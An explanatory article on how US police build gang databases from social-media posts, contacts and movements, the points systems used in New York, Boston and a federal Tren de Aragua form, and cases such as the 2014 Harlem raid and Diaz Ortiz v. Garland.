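# Police use of social-media and association data in gang arrests, and what happens when it feeds predictive policing

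## What are gang databases and predictive policing?

A gang database is a searchable set of police records that name people as gang members or associates, with the reasons for naming them. Police departments across the United States keep these databases, and social media has become a major source for them. Predictive policing uses statistical models and past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The two practices developed separately but now overlap, because a department that has labelled thousands of people as gang members has data that a model can use to rank people by risk.

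Each entry about a person is a gang label: a police record that identifies someone as a gang member or associate, whether or not a court has found it true. "Associate" reaches a good deal further than "member". The California Department of Justice (2018), in a draft rule, defined an associate as a non-member who meets with or "is seen with" members on a regular or periodic basis, and who also contributes or gains something by it. Around the labels, departments store nicknames, photographs, addresses and notes on which gangs are fighting which. The New York City Department of Investigation, in *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023), counted 16,141 people in the New York City Police Department's database in December 2022. (The Department of Investigation is the city's own watchdog, and NYPD is the police department's usual abbreviation.)

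The Chicago Office of Inspector General, in its *Review of Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"* (2019), found that the city's police kept gang information in many internal systems, forms and mapping tools rather than a single database, and received more from outside agencies. This makes it harder for people to clear their names than a single list would, since a correction in one system can leave the others unchanged.

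### Who adds the names, and why

Police add people to gang databases. In New York, officers enter names by hand under the NYPD's policy, *Criminal Group Database* (2026). Only officers from the Intelligence Bureau and certain narcotics and gun-violence units may propose someone. The officer writes a narrative and attaches supporting documents, a supervisor endorses it, and the department's Social Media Analysis and Research Team approves or rejects it. A person can be added if they have admitted membership, to an officer or on their own social-media account, or if investigators reasonably believe they belong to a gang and two independent sources identify them as a member. The Los Angeles Police Department (2021) let gang officers and other trained staff enter names in California's shared system, and its standard letter to a newly listed person attributed the listing to a "field contact" with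 officers. No judge takes part in either procedure, and New York's criteria do not require a conviction.

Police justify keeping these records mostly on practical grounds. Patrol officers and precinct detectives know their local gangs well, and a central database preserves that knowledge when they retire or transfer. Police can also use the database to anticipate violence. NYPD officials gave the Department of Investigation the example of two rival groups in a run of shootings. If police know which group the latest victim belongs to, they can add patrols where they expect that group to retaliate. Dermot Shea, then the NYPD's chief of detectives, told the City Council in 2018 that 90 per cent of the nearly 17,000 people then listed had at least one felony arrest. This is evidence against the criticism that the list is full of people with no police history, but an arrest is an accusation, and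 Shea's figures did not cover convictions.

Prosecutors were lukewarm about the database. They told the Department of Investigation that a shared gang or a rivalry can help explain the motive for an assault, but that they must prove it with admissible evidence, and a database entry is not admissible. Some doubted that the entries were current. The investigators also criticized the NYPD's policy at the time for not specifying how the database improved public safety, and they asked the department to publish an explanation.

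### Posts, contacts and movements

Police use three kinds of data to label someone a gang member, all of which come from ordinary social life. The first is what people post. In several of the files that the Department of Investigation read, officers had treated certain emojis alone as an admission of gang membership.

The second is contact. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, officers in Maryland approached Kilmar Abrego Garcia and four other people in a Home Depot car park in 2019. They noted that their database already listed one of the men as a member of the gang MS-13, and wrote up the meeting on a gang field interview sheet. The US government later deported Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in connection with his alleged membership of the same gang. Such sheets are association data, meaning records of whom a person is seen, photographed, arrested or in contact with.

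The third kind is movements, or the places where a person spends time. Two of the minors in the New York files were included partly because they frequented a "known gang location", which was the public housing where they lived.

In practice the three overlap. An NYPD representative told the investigators that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could be enough to make someone a "known associate", so a post was treated as evidence of a contact. These examples come from files that predate October 2023, when the NYPD revised its entry criteria. In February 2025, Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber testified that the department had dropped the criteria based on association and residence, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Safeguards and criteria for inclusion in the NYPD's gang database* (2025). Social-media monitoring, in which police read or collect online posts, continues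 because a person's own account can still be used to add them to the database.

### What a label can justify

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and American courts apply two standards under it. An officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime, to stop someone briefly and ask questions. An arrest requires the higher standard of probable cause, meaning facts that make it probable that the person committed a crime. Courts have declined to define either standard as a percentage.

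An officer who sees a man trying the handles of parked cars at two in the morning has reasonable suspicion and may stop him. If the officer then finds a smashed window a few cars back and the car owner's laptop under the man's arm, there is probable cause for an arrest. If instead the man is only standing on the corner and the officer recognises him from a gang file, the officer knows something about who he is but has no fact that points to a crime.

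Gang membership alone is generally not a crime in the United States. Many states instead lengthen the sentence for an offence committed for a gang's benefit, and some punish knowing participation in a gang's crimes. New York prosecutors told the Department of Investigation that affiliation alone cannot support a charge because membership is not a crime in their state. NYPD policy describes a database entry as an investigative lead and does not let officers stop someone, arrest them or take other enforcement action because of the entry alone. The second route into the database is a "reasonable belief" that someone is a gang member. This differs from reasonable suspicion, which must concern a crime.

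A gang label cannot lawfully justify an arrest by itself, but it can tip an officer's decision to make one. When a New York officer runs the name of someone they have stopped, the search returns prior arrests, open warrants and, if the person is in the gang database, the name of the gang. All of the department's roughly 33,000 uniformed officers can run that search. The NYPD told the investigators that the information can help an officer to judge a person's "motive, dangerousness, or potential involvement in nearby incidents". Officers use these judgements to decide whether to let the person go, search them or arrest them.

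It is hard to say how often being listed in a gang database changes what happens to someone. The Department of Investigation looked for people harmed by the New York database and found no evidence of any. Its investigators said there might have been no harm to find. But they also noted that other NYPD systems hold the same gang information, so no one could trace an injury to this database, and that the NYPD had not been telling people they were listed. People can't easily complain about a list they don't know they are on, so the finding is weaker than it first appears.

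### Forecasting places and forecasting people

Place-based prediction forecasts where crime will happen. The software uses the times, places and types of past incidents to map the areas where it predicts more of them, and commanders can send patrols there. Person-based prediction forecasts which individuals will commit or suffer crime, usually as a risk score. It uses a person's history with the police, such as arrests and assaults in which they were the victim, and sometimes a gang label.

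Association data is used in person-based predictive policing, not in models that forecast where burglaries will happen on a city grid. A model that ranks individuals can use their connections directly, or indirectly through a gang label that officers based on those connections. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by a task force of the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes gang databases as among the police databases that make person-based programs possible, and lists publicly available social-media posts among the inputs. The report openly argues against these tools, but on this point it is describing how they work. It also cites a finer classification by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which separates four kinds of forecast: of crimes, of future offenders, of the identity of whoever committed a past crime, and of victims.

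Person-based prediction covers potential victims, RAND's last category, as well as potential offenders, so a high score can belong to someone who is mainly in danger of getting shot. The score reflects how often people with similar records have been involved in violence. Like a gang label, it does not establish that the person has committed a crime.

### From paper files to scores

Modern police gang intelligence goes back at least to 1967, when the Chicago police set up a Gang Intelligence Unit, according to the essay *Black Power and the Police*. The unit had 38 officers at the start of 1968, and by the end of that year the police had plans for 200. It faced rising violence, with homicides in Chicago increasing from 396 in 1965 to 810 in 1970. The unit's papers are now at the Chicago History Museum, alongside those of the Red Squad, the police unit that spied on political groups.

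The unit's methods drew complaints almost from the start. In 1969, Marshall Patner, the lawyer for Blackstone Rangers leader Jeff Fort, estimated that the unit and other Chicago officers had picked Fort up more than 180 times, often with little apparent legal justification. Police had correctly identified Fort as a gang leader. But in Patner's account, they repeatedly detained him because of who they knew him to be, which they could do without a computer or a predictive model.

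By the early 1990s most large American police departments had a gang unit, and these units were moving their files onto computers. California built a statewide system, CalGang, which many agencies share. The Nation (2025) reported that the New York State Police created a statewide database in 2005, eight years before the NYPD introduced its own. The NYPD's list at first held about 34,000 names, which the department had cut by half by 2018. Computers changed who could see a gang label more than how officers assigned one. A card in a unit's drawer was available to a few dozen detectives, while an entry in a networked database could appear on any patrol officer's screen, years later and in a different precinct.

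The third stage added forecasting. Los Angeles police began to explore predictive policing with federal officials in 2008, and from 2012 Chicago police ran the Strategic Subject List, which gave people scores of up to 500 for their risk of involvement in gun violence. New York's gang database is still a list to which officers add names one at a time. The NYPD also has other software, for which it publishes separate policies, *Media Aggregation Services* (2026), on tools that gather social-media content, and *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026). In February 2026 the department removed from both policies, and from its gang database policy, the assurance that the technology does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department said it did so because public comments had highlighted the lack of standard definitions of those terms. The removal is not evidence that the department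 now uses a model to analyze posts or choose names.

A social-media post or a contact can lead to a gang label, a police record, a score and a street stop. For example, a seventeen-year-old appears in a friend's photograph. An officer who knows the friend from a gang file reads the picture as a sign of membership and proposes a gang label, and a supervisor agrees. The label is recorded where other officers can find it. If the department uses a person-based model that counts gang labels, the record raises the teenager's score, which brings the teenager to the attention of officers who have never seen the photograph. Where there is no model, as with New York's database, officers see the label itself. When an officer then stops the teenager on the street and writes down who else was there, the stop produces new association data.

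## What do police count as evidence that someone is in a gang?

Whether a friend's photograph can help put a teenager in a gang database depends on each agency's criteria. In New York, officers now need the teenager to admit membership, or two people to identify the teenager as a member. Boston police and federal immigration officers instead use points systems, and both give 2 points for a group photograph. All three agencies want to identify gang members and leave out people who merely know them, which is difficult because members' relatives, classmates and neighbours do many of the same things.

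### New York: an admission or two sources

Until October 2023, New York officers could also label someone a gang member on two lesser signs, provided they saw a consistent course of conduct. The signs were frequent presence at a gang location, possession of gang documents, association with known members, posts with known members while holding gang paraphernalia, gang scars or tattoos, and frequent use of a gang's colours and hand signs. A critical report quoted by Government Technology pointed out that someone who lived in the same public housing complex as accused members was already at a gang location, and that wearing the wrong colours supplied the second sign. The consistency requirement did little to protect such a neighbour, who would regularly be at the complex anyway.

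The NYPD has dropped that list, and its February 2026 policy keeps only admissions and identification by two sources. Using a gang's language and symbols on one's own account counts as an admission, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Update on NYPD's Implementation of DOI's 2023 Criminal Group Database Recommendations* (2025). Members who post about their gang meet that test, but so might a boy who copies a local group's signs to look tough, or a girl who posts a gang's name in memory of a dead friend. The investigators checked the files of 531 people and found screenshots for everyone whom officers had added because of their own posts, so a reviewer can see what the person posted but not what they meant by it.

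The investigators found weaker files where officers had relied on two sources instead. A few officers had named themselves as one of the two. Some entries used stock wording that the person was known as a member to a source or to the precinct, without explaining how. Two officers who rely on the same precinct file are only one source, and a member's brother may have a reputation at the precinct only because of his family. In a letter to the mayor, the NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 of the investigators' new recommendations. The February policy now bars the nominating officer from acting as a source and requires "substantive explanations" for the belief that someone is a member, but it does not define what makes a source "independent".

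The department has also changed which units can nominate someone. Until October 2023, precinct field intelligence officers, gang squad investigators and the Social Media Analysis and Research Team could do so. That team now decides on nominations from the intelligence, narcotics and gun-violence units that replaced all three as nominators. The NYPD told the investigators that these units are the right ones to nominate people because they concentrate on high-crime areas and gang activity.

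The NYPD must review each listing every two years for people under 18 and every three years for adults. It must then remove the name unless the person is in custody, is on probation or parole, or has an arrest for a violent crime, a weapon or a crime that furthered the gang's activities. Some of these grounds need not involve the gang, so someone on probation for an unrelated theft stays listed. The policy sets no limit on how old the arrest may be. Officers may not count an arrest that a court has sealed, which in New York usually happens when the case ended in the person's favour. After a removal, the NYPD permanently hides the former affiliation from its computer systems.

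These reviews often ran late. The investigators found at least 151 entries whose reviews were six months to more than five years overdue, 48 of them about minors. The NYPD blamed a vendor's coding error for the minors' delays and said the longest delay was now eight days. The department had also promised to notify parents within 60 days of listing a child, but had not completed any of these notices. The 2026 policy requires the nominating officer to send the notices and the department to audit them every quarter. It sets out a chain of reviewers for new entries but none for renewals, although the NYPD's January letter promised one.

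The NYPD argues that being listed has few consequences. New York does not lengthen sentences for gang membership or permit civil gang injunctions, which are court orders used in other states to restrict what alleged members may do. This argument is about harm, so it would hold even if many of the entries were wrong. The falling number of entries is better evidence that the new criteria are stricter. Deputy Commissioner Gerber testified, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent changes and improvements to the criminal group database policies* (2025), that the department had added 682 people since 2023 and removed 3,192. By October 2025 the database held 8,563 people, little more than half the number in December 2022. These figures also suggest that thousands of older entries could not pass a review.

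### The federal points form for Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) included a form, the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, for deciding who belonged to the gang. The form applies to Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. An officer goes through 20 items in six categories and adds up the points.

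| Category | Items and points |
|---|---|
| Judicial outcomes and official documents | Conviction under a law against the gang's activity, 10; court records that identify the person as a member, 5 |
| Self-admission | Telling an officer of membership or association, even unwittingly, as in an intercepted message, 10 |
| Criminal conduct and information | Crime with other members, 6; police or intelligence reports of membership, 4; credible witness statements, 3; detailed news reports, 2; doing business with the gang, 2 |
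| Documents and communications | Phone calls about gang business with known members, 10; written or electronic messages with known members, or several gang contacts in a phone, 6; the gang's rules or membership papers, 6; financial transactions with known members or for the gang's crimes, 3 |
| Symbolism | Tattoos that denote membership, 4; insignia, drawings or dress, 4; posts that show gang symbols or activity with known members, 2; graffiti, 2; hand signs, 2 |
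| Association | Frequent close company with known leaders and members, 2; group photos with two or more known members, 2; living with known members, 2 |

At 8 points or more, the officer validates the person as a member. At 6 or 7, the officer may do so after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers about the facts as a whole. At 5 or fewer, the officer should not validate the person but can reconsider if new information arrives. At least one scoring category must involve conduct or information from the past five years.

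Suppose a man has texted about a birthday with a cousin whom police consider a member. That is enough for 6 points, because the item covers messages that discuss business with known members "and/or are communicating with" them. A wedding photograph of him with that cousin and another known member adds 2. With a total of 8, the officer should validate him as a member of Tren de Aragua under the instructions.

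The form requires an officer to consult a supervisor and the agency's lawyers before deciding if every point comes from the symbols and associations categories, even when the total is 8 or more. A man with a tattoo (4 points) and clothing that officers read as the gang's (4 points) would get this extra check. The man with the cousin would not, because texts belong to the documents and communications category. A supervisor must still review and sign every form, and can request more information or an interview, but the lawyers need not see his case.

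Adding points together makes sense when each item is separate evidence. But the man's texts and the wedding photograph have the same innocent explanation, that his cousin is in the gang. If he also lives with the two members, his score rises to 10, though that could have the same explanation. Seven of the 20 items refer to "known members", and the guidance does not explain how officers establish that someone is one. A mistaken label can therefore spread to relatives, flatmates and friends, who gain points for contact with someone who was never in the gang.

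Federal agencies disagreed about which symbols indicate membership in the gang. *Documents appear to show how Trump admin identifies Venezuelan gang members* (Romero and Garcia, 2025) describes two documents that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed in court. One, which the ACLU attributed to Homeland Security Investigations, listed tattoos of crowns, trains, stars and clocks as identifiers, along with sports clothing from US teams that have Venezuelan players. In the other, attributed to a Border Patrol intelligence unit in El Paso, analysts concluded that Chicago Bulls clothing, clocks and roses were typical of Venezuelan culture and did not indicate membership. An officer could therefore give a clock tattoo 4 points or none, depending on which document they followed.

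In Aspen Public Radio's *Advocates say flawed 'checklist' targets Venezuelans for deportation under archaic wartime act*, Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who has written extensively about the gang, told NPR that tattoos do not identify its members. She said many young people had one of the suspect phrases tattooed because they were fans of the reggaeton singer who coined it. The ACLU's examples included a professional footballer whose tattoo of a crowned ball resembled the Real Madrid badge. These cases show that the symbols are common among people with no connection to the gang, but not how many of the validated men were outside it.

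The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that officials use "a litany of criteria" before they deport anyone. The form includes strong evidence, such as a conviction for the gang's activity, but an officer can reach the threshold without any of it. A person validated on texts and a photograph faces the same removal as a person validated on a conviction. The first version of the guidance, under which officials sent 137 men to a prison in El Salvador, ruled out court review. The attorney general amended it on 11 April 2025 to allow a reasonable time to petition a judge for habeas corpus, a challenge to the legality of a detention, but did not change the items or their points.

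### Boston's points and *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland*

Boston had a points system years before the federal form. Under the Boston Police Department's *Rule 335* (2017), 6 to 9 points made someone a "gang associate" and 10 made them a "gang member". Admitting membership and having a gang tattoo each scored 8 points, and a group photograph scored 2. Each recorded contact with a known member or associate added 2 points for a street encounter or 4 for an association in an incident report. The standard form defined association to include walking, eating or communicating with confirmed members.

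A teenager could therefore reach 10 points if officers saw him with the same friend five times, although after the first one or two, the sightings showed little except that they were still friends. CommonWealth Magazine reported that the 2 points applied even when the alleged associate was a relative. The ACLU, which opposed the database, pointed out that standing at a bus stop with a listed member could score 2 points, and that sitting with one at a school lunch table for a group project could score 5. A blue shirt could score 4, even if it was part of a school uniform. Victims could qualify too, because being targeted by a rival gang scored 8 points and one group photograph would bring the total to 10.

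Under the form attached to the rule, 10 points created a presumption of reasonable suspicion, so officers could use the point total in place of the specific facts they normally need.

The case of Cristian Diaz Ortiz, who had left El Salvador for Boston at 16, showed the weakness of that shortcut. He applied for asylum, saying that the gang MS-13 had beaten and threatened him for being an evangelical Christian. The government responded with a file from the Boston database that listed him as a "verified" and active member of MS-13 with 21 points. He had no prior arrests. The immigration judge concluded that he probably belonged to the gang, therefore doubted that he was an evangelical Christian, and denied him asylum. An immigration appeals board upheld the denial.

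All 21 points came from nine occasions on which police recorded Diaz Ortiz with people they believed to be in MS-13. Eight scored 2 points each. Officers saw him smoking marijuana with another teenager, sitting on stadium benches after hours and standing with friends outside the building where one of them lived. The ninth scored 5. School police chatted with a masked student they identified as a member, who then walked over to a group that included Diaz Ortiz. On another of the nine occasions he had a bicycle chain and padlock in his backpack, and a federal agent added a note that MS-13 members commonly use such chains in assaults.

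The federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, heard the case with seven judges. Writing for the majority of five in *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland*, Lipez (2022) found the system unreliable. Nothing in the record explained how the department had chosen the points for each item or why the threshold was 10. Officers had also applied the points erratically, giving 2 for most contacts, 5 for a similar one and none for another. The evidence was circular, since several of the friends who earned him points were themselves "verified", presumably by the same system. No report supported an inference that he had committed a crime. Federal regulations allow shared intelligence databases to hold information on a person only where there is reasonable suspicion of criminal conduct, so his street encounters should not have been in the database.

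The court sent the case back for a new decision, although the government had already deported Diaz Ortiz in 2019. Despite the criticism, the judges did not ban gang databases from immigration courts. They let the agency keep using officers' firsthand observations, as long as these were reliable and their use was fair. They did not decide whether relying on the file had violated Diaz Ortiz's right to due process.

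Judge Sandra Lynch dissented, joined by Chief Judge Jeffrey Howard. She wrote that neither the immigration judge nor the appeals board had mentioned the points, and that both had relied on Diaz Ortiz's inconsistent testimony and the people he associated with. He had denied knowing that his friends were in the gang, but not that they were in it. His expert, a former Boston police lieutenant, had said only that police might have mislabelled them. The dissenters were right that neither decision mentions the points, but the appeals board did cite his "verified" status, which he had because his points had passed the threshold.

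In 2021, Boston police stopped allowing reports of street encounters to be the only basis for a listing. The Boston Police Department's *Rule 335, Associative Violence Information System* (2025) goes further and renames the database. Ten points now only make a person eligible for listing. An analyst must also review the person's background, a supervisor must approve the entry, and the police must reasonably suspect that the person took part in a violent group's criminal activity within the past five years. Analysts review juveniles' entries every year and others at least every five years, and a privacy officer audits a random sample each quarter.

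The points for associating with gang members have barely changed. A street contact still scores 2, an association in an incident report 4, a group photograph 2 and being targeted by a rival group 8. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute that campaigns against broad police surveillance, reported that Boston's youth violence unit instructs officers to monitor the accounts of gang members' families and associates, including people whom no one suspects of wrongdoing. It also reported that the database contains people added solely for items such as Chicago Bulls clothing. Clothing scores only 4, which is below the threshold for inclusion, so officers may have scored it more than once or ignored the threshold.

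Diaz Ortiz's 21 points would probably still pass 10 today. His street encounters would not be the sole basis for listing him, because the school report fell under a different heading. His listing would therefore depend on the new suspicion requirement, which the rule describes in two ways. Analysts must suspect someone of participating in the group's criminal activity before entering them, and nothing in his file suggested that he had. But the rule's definition of reasonable suspicion refers only to being "involved in a Violent Group", and an analyst using that definition might decide that nine meetings with friends were enough.

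## How do police use social-media posts in gang cases, and how well do they read them?

Police and prosecutors use posts to fill gang databases, and they also cite them when they apply for search warrants, charge groups of people with conspiracy and oppose bail. It matters a lot whether the officer who first sees a post understands it, because a defendant may spend a year or more in jail before a defence lawyer persuades a court that the post meant something else.

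### How a post gets into a case

Police can find most posts without special powers. In New York, Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly formed a social media unit in August 2011, and the department issued rules for investigators a year later. According to MuckRock's *NYPD social media policy allows officers to create fake accounts*, officers need no permission to read public posts but need approval to log in under an alias. In 2012, Kelly also announced Operation Crew Cut, which targeted crews, loose groups of young men usually from one block or housing development. He promised to double the gang division and said the police would be "turning crew members' rising use of social media against them", as The Appeal's *We've Got One in the Sweep* recounts.

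Fake accounts let officers see what teenagers share only with their friends. *When a Facebook Like Lands You in Jail* (Robinson, 2018) cites a New York Times report that NYPD officers had posed as teenage girls and sent young people friend requests. Facebook forbids fake accounts and has told the federal government that it makes no exception for police.

With a warrant, police can also get private messages from the social-media company. Jeffrey Lane, a Rutgers University researcher who spent about three years as an outreach worker in Harlem, saw gang prosecutors move from public feeds to direct messages, because young people exaggerated in public and a court would probably find one-to-one messages more reliable. Defence lawyers have less access to these records. Lane and a co-author, writing for the American Sociological Association, described how police and prosecutors upload their warrants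 through a Facebook portal that defence lawyers cannot use. Under federal law, the companies need not give account content to anyone except the government, even in response to a subpoena. A defence lawyer who wants the other half of a conversation often depends on what the prosecution hands over, which may be thousands of unsorted pages.

Police can cite a post in a search warrant application to help show that evidence is likely to be at an address. Prosecutors can use the same post in a conspiracy case to show who knew whom and what they planned. They can also use it at a bail hearing, where the rules of evidence are looser than at trial, to argue that the defendant is dangerous.

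### The Harlem arrests of 2014

On 4 June 2014, more than 500 officers raided the Grant and Manhattanville Houses, two public housing projects in West Harlem with a long and deadly feud. Prosecutors charged 103 people from three crews (3Staccs, Make It Happen Boys and Money Avenue) with crimes including conspiracy, attempted murder and gang assault. The Associated Press (2014) reported that police arrested 40 of them that morning and that 39 were already in jail.

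According to the Los Angeles Times' *Police charge 103 in Harlem sweep of gangs involved in turf war* (2014), investigators spent four and a half years on the case and analyzed more than 40,000 calls from jails and prisons, hundreds of hours of surveillance video and more than a million social media pages. Prosecutors linked the gangs to two homicides and 50 other shootings. They alleged that the defendants had plotted against rivals in hundreds of Facebook posts and direct messages, as well as in phone videos and jail calls, and had claimed credit for attacks online. In The Intercept's *In New York Gang Sweeps, Prosecutors Use Conspiracy Laws* (2016), a spokesperson for the Manhattan district attorney said people should not over-emphasize the social media, because the case also rested on wiretaps, video and undercover work.

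Posts are especially useful for proving conspiracy, because prosecutors have to show that a defendant agreed with others to commit a crime, but not that the defendant fired a gun. Photographs and comments connect people to one another, and messages can show them discussing an attack. Lane and his colleagues studied indictments of 198 teenagers and young adults in a large north-eastern city from 2011 to 2014. Almost half of the evidence prosecutors cited referred to social media, and 190 defendants pleaded guilty or were found guilty. Lane and his co-author concluded that the indictments reduced gun violence in the areas concerned, and that social media usually helped to catch people responsible for serious shootings. They also found that some felony charges rested partly on people appearing in the same photographs.

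That last finding troubles families in public housing, where children grow up alongside whoever joins the local crew. Police arrested Maureen Mattison's two sons in a similar raid in the Bronx in 2016, and she told The Intercept that the boys were "not friends from gangs, friends from school". Prosecutors answered that the victims of the shootings would hardly recognize a description of the crews as loose and disorganized. Both could be right about the same crew, since a few members may plan shootings while the rest only appear in the pictures.

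The high conviction rate doesn't show how well prosecutors read the posts, because few of their readings went before a jury. In the Harlem case, 93 defendants pleaded guilty, according to Truthout's *Gangbusters*, which is strongly critical of the prosecutions. Some surely did so because the evidence was good. But a conspiracy conviction could bring decades in prison, so even a defendant with a reasonable innocent explanation for a photograph had a strong motive to accept a deal.

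Taylonn Murphy Jr. went to trial. His sister Tayshana, an 18-year-old basketball star, had died in the feud in September 2011. That December, Walter Sumter, whom prosecutors placed in a rival crew, posted a video mocking her death. Murphy, then 16, replied "Dead on sight beef", according to The Village Voice's *NYC's Toughest Judge Cites 'Reefer Madness,' Rosaries While Sentencing 20-Year-Old for Murder*. Two weeks later someone shot Sumter dead. A threat with an obvious motive, followed so soon by a killing, is much stronger evidence than a hand sign in a group photo.

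Prosecutors had no murder weapon or other physical evidence, but they relied on witnesses as well as posts. The Associated Press (2016) reported that two witnesses testified that Murphy had fired. Truthout reported that witnesses from the rival crew had made deals with prosecutors and that their accounts conflicted. The jury convicted Murphy, who maintained his innocence, and the judge sentenced him to 50 years to life.

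Some of the other online evidence at the trial was much weaker. Prosecutors used Palantir software to chart Murphy's Facebook activity, which fell around the date of the killing, and suggested that he was lying low. Elsewhere they treated frequent, boastful posting as a sign of gang life. The amount someone posts is not evidence if posting more and posting less both point to guilt. Prosecutors also called three raised fingers the sign of 3Staccs and showed the jury dozens of pictures of Grant residents making it, including Murphy's father's two-year-old grandson.

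The district attorney's office said the raid had made the neighbourhood safer. It attributed 19 non-fatal shootings and 50 shooting incidents to the crews since 2010, and a year after the raid it counted two non-fatal shootings and eight shooting incidents. The comparison exaggerates the fall because the earlier figures cover more than four years. Spread evenly, they come to about four non-fatal shootings and 11 incidents a year. Shootings did fall, but modestly, and chance could explain some of the drop. Six months after the raid, JJIE's *Sentencing of NY Gang Members Unlikely to Be Last Chapter in Harlem* reported that murders in the two surrounding police precincts had doubled that year. But the precincts are much larger than the two projects, and almost half of that year came before the raid.

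### Jelani Henry's "likes"

Two years before the Harlem raid, posts had already helped keep a young man in jail without a trial. Jelani Henry's older brother Asheem was a 20-year-old college student in November 2011, when prosecutors charged him and 18 others with conspiracy. According to The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing*, they cited an earlier guilty plea for a weapon and images from when he was a minor that showed him with a crew called the Goodfellas. Asheem eventually took a plea deal.

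Police arrested Jelani Henry the following April at his girlfriend's home in the Bronx. He assumed they had come about a missed court date for jumping a subway turnstile, but they charged him with two counts of attempted murder over a shooting outside a Harlem housing development. He had no convictions. The police had an eyewitness account, and Henry fitted a description of a tall, light-skinned black man. But according to Robinson, witnesses contradicted one another, and one failed to pick him out of a lineup.

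At Henry's first court appearance, the prosecutor called him a known member of a violent gang. Henry and his mother recalled that the prosecutor supported this with Goodfellas posts he had "liked" on Facebook, according to an article that Daily Kos (2014) reposted. Robinson adds that prosecutors also relied on group photos of him with boys from the neighbourhood, some of them crew members. The judge refused bail. Henry spent 19 months on Rikers Island, the city's main jail complex, including nine in solitary confinement, before his case was dismissed for lack of a speedy trial.

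Henry said he liked the posts so that his peers would not notice him or call him out. He thought of it as a safety measure, like not walking alone at night. A like is very poor evidence of membership, because a young man who had joined the Goodfellas would have liked their photos, but so might one who was afraid of them. The case was dismissed for delay, so no jury considered whether Henry was a member.

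It is hard to know how much the likes contributed to his detention. The judge might have refused bail based only on the two counts of attempted murder and an eyewitness account. But the case was thin, and the claim that he belonged to a violent gang gave the judge a reason, independent of the witnesses, to think he was dangerous.

### "Jamal" in Philadelphia

Philadelphia police labelled a high-school student a gang member before they had arrested him for anything. The Appeal's *How Philadelphia's Social Media-Driven Gang Policing Is Stealing Years From Young People* calls him Jamal, a pseudonym, and draws on research by Meredith Manchester, a law student. The city ran a programme called Focused Deterrence, which concentrates on small groups that police believe cause most of the violence. The programme was also meant to provide social services to the young people it identified, but its former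 director of social services told The Appeal that these were never provided.

Matthew York, an officer on the programme's gang task force, identified Jamal as a member of a group called HBlock. York later testified that he had relied largely on photos, tweets and Jamal's appearance in a friend's music video. In the video, Jamal calls himself a "shooter" and mimes firing at a rival group. In some tweets, Jamal made hand signs that police associated with HBlock and hinted that the group was behind local crimes.

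In September 2016, police searched Jamal's home for evidence about a recent shooting. He had no criminal record. They found a gun, but of a different calibre from the one used in the shooting, and arrested him and his sister. Detectives told him to "be a man" and confess, or they would charge her. He did not confess. They released her and charged him with illegal gun possession.

Manchester believes police may have suspected him only because of the gang label. She points out that prosecutors never produced credible evidence that he took part in the shooting and did not mention him when they described it in another case. Her inference is reasonable, but the officers may have had information they did not present in court. The posts' role after his arrest is much clearer, because prosecutors repeatedly cited them as a reason to deny him bail.

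Jamal spent two months in jail and then went under house arrest, with orders to deactivate his social-media accounts. Prosecutors tried to have his bail revoked after police arrested two alleged gang members in his back yard, although nobody alleged he was involved. They also claimed his basketball coach belonged to a gang, and withdrew the motion when they learned this was false. About two months later, someone shot at the car taking him to school. Prosecutors again asked to revoke his bail, and the judge sent him back to jail for three weeks, then released him on condition that his family leave South Philadelphia, so he finished school online.

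The programme then objected to a job he had lined up, citing posts by members of rival groups. In October 2017, a SWAT team came to his grandmother's house looking for him over a shooting that had happened while he was confined to his home across the city. A judge threw out the gun charge the next month for lack of evidence. Teachers and a coach had spoken up for Jamal, and his lawyer asked York about them in court. York replied that he did not care what others thought and said, "We look at what they put on social media." Officers who look only at posts will tend to see a teenager at his toughest, because teenagers often present themselves that way online.

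Manchester also examined the case of another Philadelphia teenager, who tweeted Meek Mill lyrics that mentioned guns. Probation officers raided his house and found a gun in someone else's bedroom, where he was playing video games. The prosecution argued that the lyrics showed the gun was his. He spent almost eight months in detention before a judge dismissed the case.

### Monitoring on a larger scale

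London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) set up Project Alpha in June 2019 to gather intelligence from social media, with part of its funding from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Its officers watch videos of drill, a form of rap whose lyrics often describe violence, and look for drug dealing on Instagram and Snapchat. An officer on the project wrote that its analysis of music videos had let police identify threats and step in before violence escalated.

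The Justice Gap's *New details revealed about Met scheme to 'scour' children's social media* examined the Met's assessment of the project's privacy risks. The Met wrote that it would "carry out profiling on a large scale", focusing on males aged 15 to 21, and would combine data from several sources. It also wrote that it would not tell people it was interested in them, because they might change their behaviour and offend more. When the Guardian asked about this in 2022, the Met denied that it profiled children on a large scale or focused on any group, and said it held little beyond the videos themselves. Either the project differed considerably from the plan or one of the two accounts was wrong. Three organizations that the Met claimed to have consulted told the Guardian that it had not consulted them.

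American police have often bought software to monitor social media. A Brennan Center explainer describes programs that provide running reports of posts about chosen topics, groups and people, and let officers analyze who associates with whom. Police can therefore collect association data on people no officer has met. The Center accepts that a specific and credible threat in a public post can justify an investigation, but it found little evidence that broad monitoring works. It cites a 2021 internal review at the Department of Homeland Security, which found that agents who tried to predict threats from online material often collected information of limited value, including memes and hyperbole.

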